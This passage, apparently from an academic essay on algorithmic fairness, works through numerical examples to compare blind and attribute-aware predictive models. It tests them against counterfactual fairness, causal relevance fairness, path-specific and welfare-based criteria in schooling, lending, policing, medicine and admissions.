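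Less accurate predictions don't always make patients much worse off. Höltgen and Oliver cite Coots and colleagues' (2023) research on diabetes screening for this point. Suppose that a blood test is worthwhile for anyone with a risk of at least 1.5 per cent, and that a blind model predicts 1.4 per cent for a patient whose risk is 1.6 per cent. The patient misses the test, but its benefits would have only slightly outweighed its drawbacks. A patient with the same prediction and a real risk of 5 per cent would lose much more. Judging the harm therefore requires knowing how far the affected patients' real risks are from the threshold, which an AUC doesn't show.

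### When the records of the outcome are biased

All these comparisons treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Kusner and colleagues describe a case where this would be a mistake. A city wants to predict crime to decide where to send police, and it uses arrests as its record of crime. Because of past segregation, people of different races live in different neighbourhoods, and police make more arrests where they patrol more. A resident with no arrest may have committed a crime without being caught.

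In the earlier example of two neighbourhoods, group 1 makes up 80 per cent of East and 20 per cent of West. If 10 per cent of people in each group commit a crime, and police catch 60 per cent of offenders in East but only 20 per cent in West, the arrest rate is 6 per cent in East and 2 per cent in West. A model that has data on neighbourhood predicts these rates with or without data on race, because the bias comes from where the police patrol.

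Suppose instead that the police catch 60 per cent of offenders from group 1 and 20 per cent from group 0, wherever they live. An aware model predicts 6 per cent for group 1 and 2 per cent for group 0, so it has learned the bias of the police. A blind model can use only neighbourhood, and predicts 5.2 per cent for East and 2.8 per cent for West. Its average predictions for the two groups differ by 1.4 points, compared with 4 for the aware model. Removing the protected attribute reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it, because neighbourhood is correlated with group.

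If the city tested the two models on new arrests, the aware model would seem more accurate, even though it is less accurate about who commits crimes. If the same bias affects the test records, a drop in accuracy after removing an attribute is therefore not a reason to use that attribute.

Records can also understate how much help a group needs. Bird and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Obermeyer and others of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used health care spending to measure illness, but Black patients had lower spending than equally ill white patients. If race still predicted lower spending after the model accounted for the other features, adding race would have lowered Black patients' scores further.

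The same could happen at the school in the earlier example, where 50 of the 100 pupils with a recorded disability had difficulties, as did 90 of the other 900. Suppose teachers notice only 5 of those 50, perhaps because they blame the others' poor marks on the disability itself. An aware model trained on these records predicts a risk of 5 per cent for pupils with a disability, and the blind model predicts 9.5 per cent. Both figures are far below the actual 50 per cent, but the blind model's higher figure gives these pupils a better chance of help.

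A record can also be accurate and still reflect an injustice. If employers discriminate against women, women have a lower chance of finding work, as the defenders of the Austrian algorithm argued. Better records wouldn't change that prediction, so the objection to using gender would have to be Hellman's, that refusing women training compounds the injustice.

### Who gains and who loses

In most of these studies, removing the attribute hardly changed overall accuracy. This suggests that institutions often lose less by ignoring the attribute than they might think, but it doesn't show that the people concerned lose little. In the example of the 1,000 pupils, if a predicted risk of 50 per cent or more counts as a prediction of difficulties, the blind model predicts no difficulties for anyone and is right about the 860 pupils who have none. The aware model predicts difficulties for the 100 pupils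 with a recorded disability. It is right about 50 of them and about 810 of the other pupils, which also makes 860. Both models are therefore 86 per cent accurate, but only the aware model identifies any of the 140 pupils who have difficulties.

The effects on particular groups vary more, and they don't all go in the same direction:

| Prediction | Group | Effect of removal on the group's predicted risk | Use of the prediction | Effect of removal on the group |
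|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping out of an online degree | Students with high financial need | Slightly higher | Brings help | Slightly better off |
| Not completing a course | Black students in Virginia | Lower | Brings help | Worse off |
| Long-term unemployment | Women in the Swiss data | Lower | Excludes from training | Better off |
| Reoffending | Women in Broward County | Higher | Can lead to detention | Worse off |

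An institution can see who would gain and who would lose from removing a protected attribute if it fits models with and without the attribute to its own records and compares the decisions each person would get. It needs data on the attribute to do this, even if it then chooses the model without it.

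## How fairness criteria judge the two cases, and the dilemma that results

Comparing models in this way shows who gains and who loses when an institution leaves out a protected attribute, but it doesn't determine which model is fair. Researchers have proposed formal criteria for judging fairness, several of which depend on causal relationships.

### Counterfactual fairness and the visually impaired driver

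Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for any person with features x and attribute a,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every value a′ that the attribute could take. Here Ŷ(A←a′) is the prediction the person would have received had their attribute been a′. The twin test compares two people with identical features. Counterfactual fairness compares one person with what that person would have been like, and the features may differ too, because the attribute may have shaped them.

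Beigang tests the definition on a department of transport that predicts people's accident rates to decide who gets a driving licence. Its model uses only a measure of driving ability, which a severe visual impairment reduces. Suppose the department scores ability out of 100, the impairment (A = 1) costs a driver 30 points, and U is the score the driver would get without it. The model turns the score into a yearly accident risk in per cent:

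X = U − 30A

Ŷ = (100 − X) / 5

An applicant with the impairment scores 40, so the model predicts a risk of 12 per cent. Working out what it would have predicted without the impairment takes three steps, which Kusner and colleagues adopt from Pearl:

1. Abduction: infer the background factors from what is known about the person. A score of 40 with the impairment means that U is 70.
2. Action: replace the equation for the attribute with the other value. Here, set A to 0.
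3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on the attribute. The score becomes 70 and the predicted risk 6 per cent.

(When the data don't fix U exactly, the first step gives a range of values with probabilities, which is why the definition compares probabilities.)

Since 12 and 6 differ, the model violates counterfactual fairness, even though it doesn't take the protected attribute as an input. Beigang thinks this is the wrong result. It seems fair to predict accidents from how well a person drives, whatever the reason. A department that followed the criterion would have to license people based on how well they would drive if they could see. He concludes that a prediction can be fair without being counterfactually fair.

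Kusner and colleagues let the user decide which attributes are protected, so a defender could reply that the department was wrong to include eyesight where driving is concerned. But without eyesight on the list, the criterion would give visually impaired drivers no protection, even against a model that greatly overestimated their risk.

A predictor always satisfies counterfactual fairness if it uses only variables that the attribute doesn't affect. It may also use affected variables if the attribute's influence cancels out, as in the aware model of the red car example. A blind model therefore passes in the bank's standard case, where ethnicity affects neither repayment nor the applicant's finances. If prejudiced employers turn people away, a blind model that uses employment generally fails, and the bank would have to use the applicant's qualifications instead. So counterfactual fairness can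 be much stricter than unawareness for a lender.

Suppose that, among the 1,000 pupils at the school with the same test score, disability doesn't affect the score but causes the whole difference in risk between pupils with a disability (50 per cent) and those without (10 per cent). The blind model satisfies counterfactual fairness because it predicts 14 per cent for a pupil with or without a disability, even though this underestimates the risk for pupils who have one. The aware model predicts that risk correctly but violates the criterion, because a pupil who receives a prediction of 50 per cent would have received 10 per cent without the disability.

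### Assumptions behind the comparison

*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a hypothetical example from university admissions, in which barriers in early schooling lower girls' entrance exam scores. Demographic parity, a group criterion, would require the university to admit women and men at the same rate. Counterfactual fairness would instead require it to give each woman the chance of admission she would have had as a man, so the university would have to estimate how much the barriers lowered her score.

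That estimate depends on equations that no data can confirm. Suppose drivers with the visual impairment score 40 on average and other drivers 70, with the same spread. One driver with the impairment scores 50. If the impairment lowers every affected driver's score by 30 points, this driver would have scored 80 without it. If a driver's score with the impairment doesn't help predict their score without it, the best guess is 70. Both assumptions fit the records equally well, because nobody takes the test both with and without the impairment.

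In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), Silva, one of the four researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, shows that the choice of assumption matters. A model that rates drivers by their distance from their own group's average satisfies demographic parity under both assumptions, but it is counterfactually fair only under the first. Silva uses an argument of this kind against a 2023 paper in which Rosenblatt and Witter held that the two criteria are equivalent.

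Another difficulty arises when an institution has data only on people who have already overcome an obstacle. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, imagine a law school applicant whose disability halves the time they can study. Anyone who applies despite this is probably exceptional. Yet the usual causal models assume that disabled applicants, had they not been disabled, would on average look like the other applicants. A prediction based on these models would treat an exceptional candidate as an ordinary one.

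Suppose, for example, that without a disability, people's scores would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, that the disability lowers a person's score by 15 points, and that only people who score at least 60 apply. Applicants without the disability then average 80. Those with it average 72.5, but would have averaged 87.5 without it. A model fitted to the applicants alone would estimate the disability's effect as 7.5 points, the gap between the two groups' averages, and would therefore estimate that the disabled applicants would have averaged only 80 without it.

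Silva replies that a counterfactually fair predictor does recognise the disabled candidate. If a disability never raises anyone's score, then of two applicants with the same score, the disabled one would have scored at least as high without the disability, and the other would have scored no higher with one. A predictor that rises with both the actual and the hypothetical score therefore ranks the disabled applicant at least as high as the other. In the example, this holds even with the wrong estimate of 7.5 points. The ranking goes in the right direction, as Silva argues, but the correction is half as large as it should be, which is what concerns Fawkes and colleagues.

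Silva takes more seriously the objection that the disabled applicant may still be less likely to graduate, because the obstacles that lowered their scores continue at law school. He grants that one may wonder whether a favourable prediction does such a candidate "any favors", and that a less demanding programme might serve some of them better. But he considers it fatalist merely to refuse people because of their odds, and answers that institutions could take on more of the burden of failure. A university could make it easy to transfer to a more suitable programme, and a government or charity could cover some of the risk on a loan to a business owner who faces prejudice.

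This is a reasonable defence where the alternative is to turn someone away. It doesn't apply to the school, because a counterfactually fair prediction leaves out the extra risk that a disability brings, and that risk is the reason to offer help.

### From wrongful discrimination to causal relevance

Beigang keeps the causal approach but looks for a criterion that distinguishes wrongful from permissible discrimination. He draws on Eidelson (2015), who argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it shows disrespect for the personhood of those it disfavours. On this account, personhood has two sides, equality and autonomy.

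Beigang turns the account into three conditions for wrongful discrimination. A person suffers it if someone treats them less favourably than another actual or hypothetical person, if a difference in a sensitive trait helps explain this, and if the treatment fails either to recognise their equal moral worth or to treat them as an individual. Refusing a driving licence to someone who can't see the road meets the first two conditions but not the third. Since it is unclear what it would mean for a model to recognise anyone's moral worth, Beigang uses the requirement to treat people as individuals.

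For Eidelson, this means giving reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has used their autonomy to shape their life. Beigang reasons that a model which puts too much weight on a protected attribute must put too little on the person's character and choices. He then measures both weights by causal effects. The effect of the attribute on the outcome, for a person with attribute a and features x, is

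α(Y) = P(Y(A←a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) − P(Y(A←a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a)

and α(Ŷ) is the same difference for the prediction. Causal relevance fairness holds if, for any value a and any features x,

α(Ŷ) ≤ α(Y)

So the attribute must not affect the prediction more than it affects the outcome. In the driving example, the impairment raises the predicted risk by 6 percentage points. The model passes if the impairment raises the real risk by at least 6 points, but fails if the real effect is only 4 points, because the prediction then overstates the effect.

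The step from Eidelson's account to this inequality is open to question. Beigang writes that treating someone as an individual means giving the right weight to all the relevant factors. But his inequality rules out only weights that are too large, and a weight can also be too small.

Eidelson's own view has no such asymmetry. In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), he argued that the duty doesn't require people to give up generalisations. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), he adds that ignoring race can itself be a failure to treat people as individuals, when it leads an evaluator to misread the evidence of a person's character. If racial bias distorts some of the indicators that colleges use in admissions, respect for applicants as individuals is a reason to take race into account to cancel the bias. By the same reasoning, a school that ignores a pupil's attention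 disorder, and so mistakes unfinished work for laziness, fails to treat that pupil as an individual, which is a complaint that Beigang's inequality leaves out.

The account is controversial. Thomsen, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, raises the rival thesis that disrespect bears on the character and blameworthiness of the person who discriminates. If that were the only way disrespect mattered, it would be a poor basis for judging a model, which has no character to blame. Causal relevance fairness would then need some other support, though it might still match people's judgements about particular cases.

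### Five causal structures

Beigang compares the two criteria on five structures, which differ in whether the attribute affects the outcome, the prediction or both.

| Structure | Effect on the outcome | Effect on the prediction | Beigang's example | Counterfactual fairness | Causal relevance fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | None | Some | Using ethnicity to predict reoffending | Violated | Violated |
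| (b) | Some | Larger | Giving a pupil's learning disability too much weight | Violated | Violated |
| (c) | Some | Equal or smaller | Letting a visual disability raise a predicted accident risk | Violated | Satisfied |
| (d) | Some | None | Ignoring a relevant attribute, as in affirmative action | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| (e) | None | None | Leaving ethnicity out of a prediction of creditworthiness | Satisfied | Satisfied |

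In (b), a model predicts that a pupil will do terribly because of a learning disability that actually has only a slight effect. Both criteria rule this out, which protects the pupil from an unduly low prediction.

The criteria disagree only about (c), where Beigang expects most people to agree with causal relevance fairness. The difference matters at the school, because causal relevance fairness allows an aware model that raises the predicted risk of pupils with a disability by exactly the right amount. One of the worst features of counterfactual fairness is that it bans this model, which identifies those pupils.

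However, it doesn't require the school to use that model. The blind model in the example of the 1,000 pupils has structure (d), since the disability raises the real risk by 40 points but doesn't change the predicted risk. This model passes both criteria, so a school that checked it against either would find nothing wrong, even if 50 pupils with a disability went without help they need. A model that raised the predicted risk by 5 points instead of 40 would also pass the newer criterion, and these pupils would still go without help.

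Beigang says that ignoring a relevant attribute seems permissible "in many cases" and gives affirmative action as his example. There, ignoring the attribute spares members of a disadvantaged group a prediction that would count against them. He doesn't discuss cases where ignoring it harms them.

Whether a case belongs under (d) or (e) depends on the facts. Estimates by Kim and Kim suggest that disability has no effect on results at the Open University. If that is right, a model there that is not influenced by disability would fall under (e).

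### Testing the inequality as written

The definition applies to any value of the attribute, so it covers pupils without a disability as well as pupils with one. It also doesn't specify whether the outcome should be something good or something bad. Both points change the result. Assume that a pupil without a disability would face a 50 per cent risk if they had one. The blind model then fares as follows:

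| Pupils | Outcome predicted | Effect of their status on the outcome | Effect on the blind prediction | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a disability | Has difficulties | +40 points | 0 | Satisfied |
| Without a disability | Has difficulties | −40 points | 0 | Violated |
| With a disability | Succeeds | −40 points | 0 | Violated |
| Without a disability | Succeeds | +40 points | 0 | Satisfied |

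Not having a disability lowers the risk of difficulties by 40 points but has zero effect on the blind model's prediction. Zero is greater than −40, so the model breaks the rule for the 900 pupils without a disability. It also breaks the rule for pupils with a disability if the outcome is changed from difficulties to success. Predicting an 86 per cent chance of success for everyone gives the same information as predicting a 14 per cent chance of difficulties, yet for these pupils only the prediction of difficulties satisfies the rule.

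Taken literally, the definition must hold for both groups at once. For pupils with a disability, the effect on the prediction may be at most 40 points. For the others it may be at most −40, so having a disability must raise the prediction by at least 40. A model therefore passes only if its effect is exactly 40 points, and the blind model fails. The inequality becomes an equation in this way whenever the effects are equal and opposite in the two groups. Rejecting the blind model would be a good result at the school, but requiring equality contradicts Beigang's verdict on (d), and on every case of (c) in which the effect on the prediction is smaller than the real one.

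The wording also matters in (b), where Beigang's example is about a pupil's performance. Suppose a disability lowers the pupil's chance of doing well by 5 points, but lowers the model's prediction of that chance by 40. Since −40 is less than −5, the inequality holds, and the model passes despite greatly exaggerating the disability's effect.

The results in Beigang's table follow only if a stands for having the trait that puts people at a disadvantage and Y is the outcome that counts against them, such as an accident, a new offence or difficulties at school. Beigang seems to have this convention in mind, since he speaks of the "presence" of a protected attribute. It is natural for a disability but less so for sex, where an institution would first have to decide which sex the criterion protects, and the answer could differ between car insurance and hiring.

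Even then, a model that predicted a lower risk for pupils with a disability than for others would pass causal relevance fairness, because the disability's effect on the prediction would be negative. Such a model would be worse for these pupils than one that ignored the disability. Beigang also says that the two criteria coincide when an attribute has no effect on the outcome. Under the convention this isn't quite true, because causal relevance fairness would still allow the attribute to have a negative effect on the prediction.

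A small change to the criterion fixes all of these problems. It should require the effect on the prediction to lie between zero and the effect on the outcome, whether the effect on the outcome is positive or negative. Every entry in the table then matches Beigang's intended verdict, for both groups and both ways of naming the outcome. The school's blind model also always satisfies the revised criterion, since an effect of zero is always allowed.

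### Protecting only the people whom the attribute doesn't affect

*Fairness on Principal Stratum* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) requires counterfactual fairness only for individuals whose protected attribute has no causal effect on their own outcome. In its example, a college should not treat applicants differently because of a leg disability, but a coach choosing runners may naturally consider it.

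Applying this criterion at the school requires sorting pupils by whether they would have difficulties with a disability and without one. The criterion covers pupils who would have difficulties either way and those who would have none either way. It leaves out pupils who would have difficulties only with a disability or only without one.

Of the 100 pupils with a disability, 50 have difficulties, and 10 would have had difficulties even without the disability. If a disability never prevents difficulties, then those 10 would have them with or without it, 50 pupils would have none in either case, and the remaining 40 have them because of the disability. The criterion applies only to the first two groups, so a blind model can overlook all 40 pupils in the third group without violating it, even though they are the ones the school most needs to find.

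The aware model does worse on this criterion. It raises the predicted risk of all 100 pupils, including the 60 whose disability doesn't affect whether they have difficulties. With a threshold of 30 per cent, these 60 get extra teaching that they would not have got without a disability, so the school's decisions violate the criterion. The school can't treat them separately because it never observes the same pupil with and without a disability, and so can't identify them. If a disability might also prevent difficulties in some pupils, the school knows only that between 40 and 60 are unaffected.

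Li and colleagues therefore derive statistical bounds for testing their criterion, and a way to meet it while changing as few decisions as possible. Principal fairness, a related criterion that groups people by how a decision would affect their outcome, has the same problem. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (2023) shows that in general nobody can evaluate it, even with unlimited data.

This approach gives the expected result for the bank. If ethnicity affects nobody's repayment, the criterion covers every applicant and coincides with counterfactual fairness. It also fits the coach, who may consider a disability that slows a runner down. But it does not require anyone to consider a disability when doing so would benefit a pupil.

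### Matching the real effect along permitted paths

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) make a stricter proposal in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*. They separate the paths that can connect an attribute with a prediction: directly, through features that the attribute influences, and through background characteristics that are merely correlated with it. Someone must then decide which of these paths an institution may use. For this they borrow the term "business necessity" from American law, where it allows an employer, for instance, to use a job-related requirement even if it affects groups differently.

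For each path, the rule is:

- If the path is permitted, the effect on the prediction must equal the effect on the real outcome.
- If the path is not permitted, the effect on the prediction must be zero.

Earlier work imposed only the second requirement and did not constrain the effect along permitted paths. The new rule also prohibits a model from making that effect larger or smaller than it is.

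Plečko and Bareinboim apply the rule to COMPAS scores in Broward County. They suppose that a court permits differences which arise from defendants' age and sex, but not the direct effect of race or its effect through criminal records and charges. The table gives each path's contribution, in percentage points, to the difference between non-white and white defendants:

| Path | Actual reoffending | COMPAS prediction | Adjusted prediction | Permitted? |
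|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.7 | No |
| Through criminal records and charges | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 | No |
| Through age and sex | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 | Yes |

The margins of error are between 1 and 3 points. COMPAS fails on the first two paths, where the effect should be zero, and passes on the third, where its effect of 3.8 points is close enough to the real 3.2. The researchers' adjusted model passes on all three. If the court had permitted the path through criminal records, the adjusted model would have failed on that path because it leaves out a real difference of about 5 points.

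At the school, the result also depends on which paths are permitted. If the school may use the effect of disability on learning, its model must include the full 40 points, so the aware model passes and the blind one fails. If it may not, the results are reversed. A school could also permit the path through missed lessons but not the path through a teacher who marks disabled pupils down.

Permitting no paths leads to demographic parity, and permitting all of them leads to predictive parity, which for risk scores amounts to calibration. No model can satisfy both criteria if the attribute is related to the outcome, except in degenerate cases. In his doctoral thesis, *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), Beigang proves a similar conflict between counterfactual fairness and predictive parity under certain conditions. Plečko and Bareinboim think their approach makes such conflicts less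 discouraging, because an institution can permit some paths without permitting all of them. But they leave the choice of paths to "societal consensus and legal requirements", and call the choice in their own COMPAS example arbitrary.

Matching effects in a prediction doesn't guarantee matching effects in a decision, because a threshold can magnify a small difference, as in the income prospects example. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), the same researchers show how to separate, for each path, the part of a gap in decisions that comes from real outcomes from the part that the threshold adds. They want regulators to say when it is acceptable for a threshold to magnify a difference.

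### The dilemma

A hypothetical university predicts which applicants will fail to graduate. Of 1,000 applicants with the same marks, 100 come from a disadvantaged group and have a 50 per cent risk of failing because they have to work long hours to support themselves. The other 900 have a 10 per cent risk. The university ignores group membership, so it predicts a 14 per cent risk for everyone and judges all applicants on equal terms. Many people would accept this as a modest form of affirmative action, even if they would also want the university to support the students it admits.

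These numbers are the same as the school's. In both cases the attribute raises the real risk by 40 points but leaves the predicted risk unchanged, and the same causal diagram can represent both. A criterion that depends only on people's attributes, features, outcomes and predictions, and on the causal relations between them, must therefore classify both cases as fair or both as unfair. If it allows institutions to ignore a relevant attribute, it classifies the school as fair even though the school leaves 50 pupils without the help they need, and if it doesn't, it classifies the university as unfair.

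Counterfactual fairness and causal relevance fairness permit leaving out the protected attribute, as does demographic parity, since the predictions made without it are the same for everyone. Calibration within each group rules this out, because people in the smaller group receive a prediction of 14 per cent but half of them go on to have the outcome.

One response is to accept that the school's prediction is fair and criticize something else, such as the school's failure to look after its pupils. Beigang's thesis allows this because it separates the fairness of predictions from the fairness of allocations. The response is consistent, but the pupils lose their help because of what the model leaves out, and a school that audited only its predictions would never discover this. The response is also hard to reconcile with Beigang's premise that treating people as individuals means giving every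 relevant factor the right weight.

The opposite response is to require accurate predictions everywhere and pursue affirmative action openly when making decisions. The university would predict 50 per cent for the disadvantaged applicants and then apply a different threshold to them, as Lipton and colleagues recommend, or reserve a minimum number of places, which Silva mentions as a legitimate aim of a decision. This works well for the university, and staff would also know which students are likely to need support.

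A rule of accuracy works less well for the bank. Among Americans with the same credit score, Black borrowers fall behind on payments more often than white borrowers, so the rule would require lenders to record race and lower Black applicants' scores. A lender could offset this with a separate approval threshold, but the law would have to let it use race twice, and applicants would have to trust it to set the threshold as carefully as it lowered the scores. People who object to the use of race in credit scoring would probably object to this too.

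Limiting the criterion to unaffected people, as Li and colleagues do, avoids condemning the university but does not help the school's 40 affected pupils. Of the proposals here, only the rule of permitted paths can give both verdicts that many people want. Society could permit the path from disability to difficulties at the school, which would require the school to take account of it. It could also forbid the path from disadvantage to failure at the university.

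Since the two diagrams are the same, they cannot justify the different choice. The obvious justification is that the school helps people with a high predicted risk while the university turns them away, but the diagrams leave this difference out because they stop at the prediction.

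## Judging an omission by whether it leaves the person worse off

A prediction usually makes little difference to anyone until someone acts on it. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, argues that it is a mistake to look for one formal criterion that makes a whole decision procedure morally permissible. A prediction should be accurate, while a decision should allocate some good as usefully as possible in the circumstances. Beigang treats the fairness of the estimate (predictive fairness) and the fairness of who gets what (allocative fairness) as separate problems.

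Leaving out disability can therefore be acceptable in the school's prediction but harmful in its decision. The blind model doesn't exaggerate the effect of anyone's disability, so the prediction may be fair. But with a threshold of 30 per cent, the school will leave some disabled pupils without the help they need unless it takes their disability into account in some other way, such as by having a specialist see every disabled pupil.

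Other writers also separate prediction from decision but use different terms. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* reserves "fairness" for predictions and "justice" for the principle that allocates the good. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz argue in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* that fairness concerns the consequences of decisions for people's lives, not predictions. Whichever terms the school uses, it has to examine its decisions to find out whether the omission does harm.

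### The welfare test

The simplest way to do this is to compare what people receive under the blind predictor with what they would receive under the aware one. Let d be 1 for a person who gets the good and 0 for a person who doesn't, and let v be what the good is worth to that person. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, define the welfare of group a as the average

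W(a) = E[v · d | A = a]

Leaving out the attribute harms a group if W(a) is lower with the blind predictor than with the aware one, and benefits it if W(a) is higher.

Suppose that extra teaching is worth 1 to a pupil who would otherwise have difficulties and 0 to any other pupil. With a threshold of 30 per cent, the welfare of pupils with a disability is 0 under the blind model and 0.5 under the aware one, so the omission harms them. Now suppose that the university rejects applicants with a predicted risk of 30 per cent or more, and that a place is worth 1 to everyone. The blind model leads to no rejections, so the disadvantaged applicants' welfare is 1. Under the aware model it is 0, so the omission benefits them. The welfare test therefore separates two cases that the causal diagrams could not.

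The result at the university depends on how much students lose by not graduating. If those who don't graduate end up with debts that make their place worth −k, the average value of a place to these applicants is 0.5 − 0.5k, so ignoring their disadvantage benefits them only if k is less than 1.

When places are limited, one group's gain is often another's loss. In a 2023 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three co-authors cite a distinction between polar settings, where people's interests compete, and non-polar settings, where they broadly agree. College admissions are polar, while diabetes screening is not, because testing one patient doesn't prevent testing another. In a polar setting, the welfare test shows who gains and loses, but someone still has to decide whose claim is stronger.

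### A blind bank that lends to nobody

In an example from Ben-Porat and colleagues, ignoring the attribute leaves both groups and the bank worse off. It involves a feature that is a good sign in one group and a bad sign in the other. They mention that having children goes with more time at work for men and less for women. Suppose, then, that a bank has 1,200 loan applicants who would repay as follows:

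| | With children | Without children |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 of 300 | 100 of 300 |
| Women | 100 of 300 | 200 of 300 |

The bank earns 200 euros on each repaid loan and loses 300 euros on each default. It breaks even when the chance of repayment, p, satisfies 200p = 300(1 − p), which gives p = 3/5.

An aware bank lends to men with children and women without children, because each has a 2/3 chance of repaying. Half of the men and half of the women get a loan. Of these 600 borrowers, 400 repay and 200 default, so the bank makes 80,000 − 60,000 = 20,000 euros.

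A blind bank can separate applicants only by whether they have children. Half of the applicants with children would repay, and so would half of those without. Both rates are below 3/5, so the bank lends to nobody and earns nothing. No applicant gains, because those the aware bank turns down get no loan from the blind bank either. Men and women repay equally often overall, so the bank might easily have concluded that sex was irrelevant.

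The result requires a break-even point between 1/2 and 2/3. If the bank earned 300 euros on a good loan and lost 200 on a bad one, it would break even at 2/5, and a blind bank would lend to everyone. It would make 60,000 euros instead of the aware bank's 80,000, but twice as many people would get loans. If a loan is, on average, worth having for every type of applicant, as Ben-Porat and colleagues assume, both groups would gain from the omission at the bank's expense. But two thirds of the additional borrowers would default, and if default does them lasting damage, they might have been better off without the loan.

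### Diabetes screening

Corbett-Davies and Goel give a medical example based on survey data from about 15,000 American adults. Asian patients are more likely to have diabetes than white patients of the same age and body mass index. Suppose doctors offer a blood test to anyone with an estimated risk of at least 1.5 per cent. If the estimate ignores race, the effective threshold is about 3 per cent for Asian patients and 1 per cent for white patients. As a result, some Asian patients miss a test they would be better off having, and some white patients take one they would be better off without.

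The expected loss to each person is small because these patients' risks are close to the threshold. An Asian patient with a risk just under 3 per cent who misses the test loses about as much as the test costs, and a white patient with a risk of 1 per cent who takes it loses about a third of its cost.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also prove a general result for cases where there are enough tests for everyone, one person's test doesn't affect anyone else, and costs and benefits are the same for all patients. If the attribute reveals differences in risk among people with the same blind score, and some people's risks are close to the threshold, no blind policy produces the greatest total benefit.

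### When using the attribute makes a group worse off

That proof assumes that the institution knows people's true risks. Real models estimate risks from limited data, and adding an attribute can then harm some of the people who disclose it. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2023), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose two conditions for what they call the fair use of group attributes. Each group should get predictions at least as accurate as it would without the attribute, and no group should be able to get more accurate predictions by claiming to be another group. If R(g) is the error rate for group g, then for every g:

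R(g), aware model ≤ R(g), blind model

R(g), own group reported ≤ R(g), any other group reported

One study tested two versions of a model that screens people for sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. The blind version ignored sex and age group, and the aware version used both.

| Group | People | Error, blind model | Error, aware model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
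| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Adding sex and age made the model more accurate overall but less accurate for young men and older women, on both the training data and separate test data. On the training data, the model made only about three more errors among the older women and one or two more among the young men. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend a statistical test to check whether such differences are due to chance.

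This problem arises with aware models that are too simple to predict each group's own average outcome. The sleep apnoea model, for example, adds one fixed amount for a person's sex and another for their age group, so it can't represent a combination whose effect differs from the sum of the two. An aware model that predicted each group's average exactly could not have this problem, at least when accuracy is measured by squared error.

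An invented example from the same paper shows how this can harm a group. Of 101 people, all 25 young men and all 25 older women have a condition, while none of the 24 young women or 27 older men do. A blind model predicts that nobody has it and makes 50 errors. The best model that adds a weight for sex to a weight for age makes only 24 errors, but all of them are about young women, for whom the blind model was always right.

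An institution can fix this by giving each group the predictions of whichever model is more accurate for it. In the sleep apnoea data, older women would get the blind model's predictions, but the institution would still need to know their age and sex to choose that model for them.

Both conditions concern accuracy, so they measure welfare only when people want accurate predictions. Patients usually do, but a loan applicant who is unlikely to repay may prefer an inaccurate prediction. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails in such polar settings.

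### Fairness rules that leave every stakeholder worse off

Institutions may also try to protect groups by requiring their decisions to satisfy a fairness criterion. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) proves that several such criteria almost always lead to policies that every stakeholder likes less than some available alternative.

Their example is a college with limited places. Everyone on the admissions committee wants more graduates and more students from an under-represented group, but they disagree about how to balance these aims. The value that a committee member places on admitting an applicant with features x is

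u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ · G

where G is 1 if the applicant belongs to the under-represented group and 0 otherwise. The weight λ is zero or more, and each member may choose a different one. A policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if the college could adopt another policy, with no more places, that every member prefers.

To avoid being dominated, a policy must admit the strongest applicants within each group, though the cut-off may differ between groups. Lipton and colleagues used the same reasoning to argue for group thresholds.

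Now suppose the college must also satisfy counterfactual equalised odds. Among applicants who would graduate if admitted, both groups must have the same admission rate, and the same must hold among applicants who would not graduate. The college must meet these two conditions and keep to the number of places, but it has only two cut-offs to choose, so it could meet all three conditions only through a coincidence in the data.

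The theorem also covers principal fairness and counterfactual fairness, including versions that restrict only some causal paths. It makes several assumptions:

- Stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting if there is room, and on how to rank applicants within each group. They can disagree only about how to compare applicants from different groups.
- The value of admitting an applicant varies continuously, so large numbers of applicants don't tie.
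- One person's admission doesn't affect another person's outcome.

"Almost always" here means that exceptions exist, but a distribution of applicants picked at random has zero probability of being one. The theorem doesn't cover demographic parity, equal false positive rates or counterfactual predictive parity, which requires rejected applicants in each group to have been equally likely to graduate if admitted. It also leaves out stakeholders who value a fairness criterion for its own sake and might accept fewer graduates and less diversity to satisfy it.

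In this example, where the college uses only race and a test score, counterfactual fairness requires the college to admit by lottery if applicants might have had any test score in the other group. The highest chance of admission any applicant has must equal the average chance of the people that applicant might have been in the other group, which here means everyone in it. An average can equal the maximum only if everyone has the maximum, so everyone in the other group must have the same chance as this applicant. The same comparison in the other direction extends this to the applicant's own group. The college doesn't need a lottery if race changes everyone's score by the same fixed amount, because it can then set cut-offs that differ by that amount.

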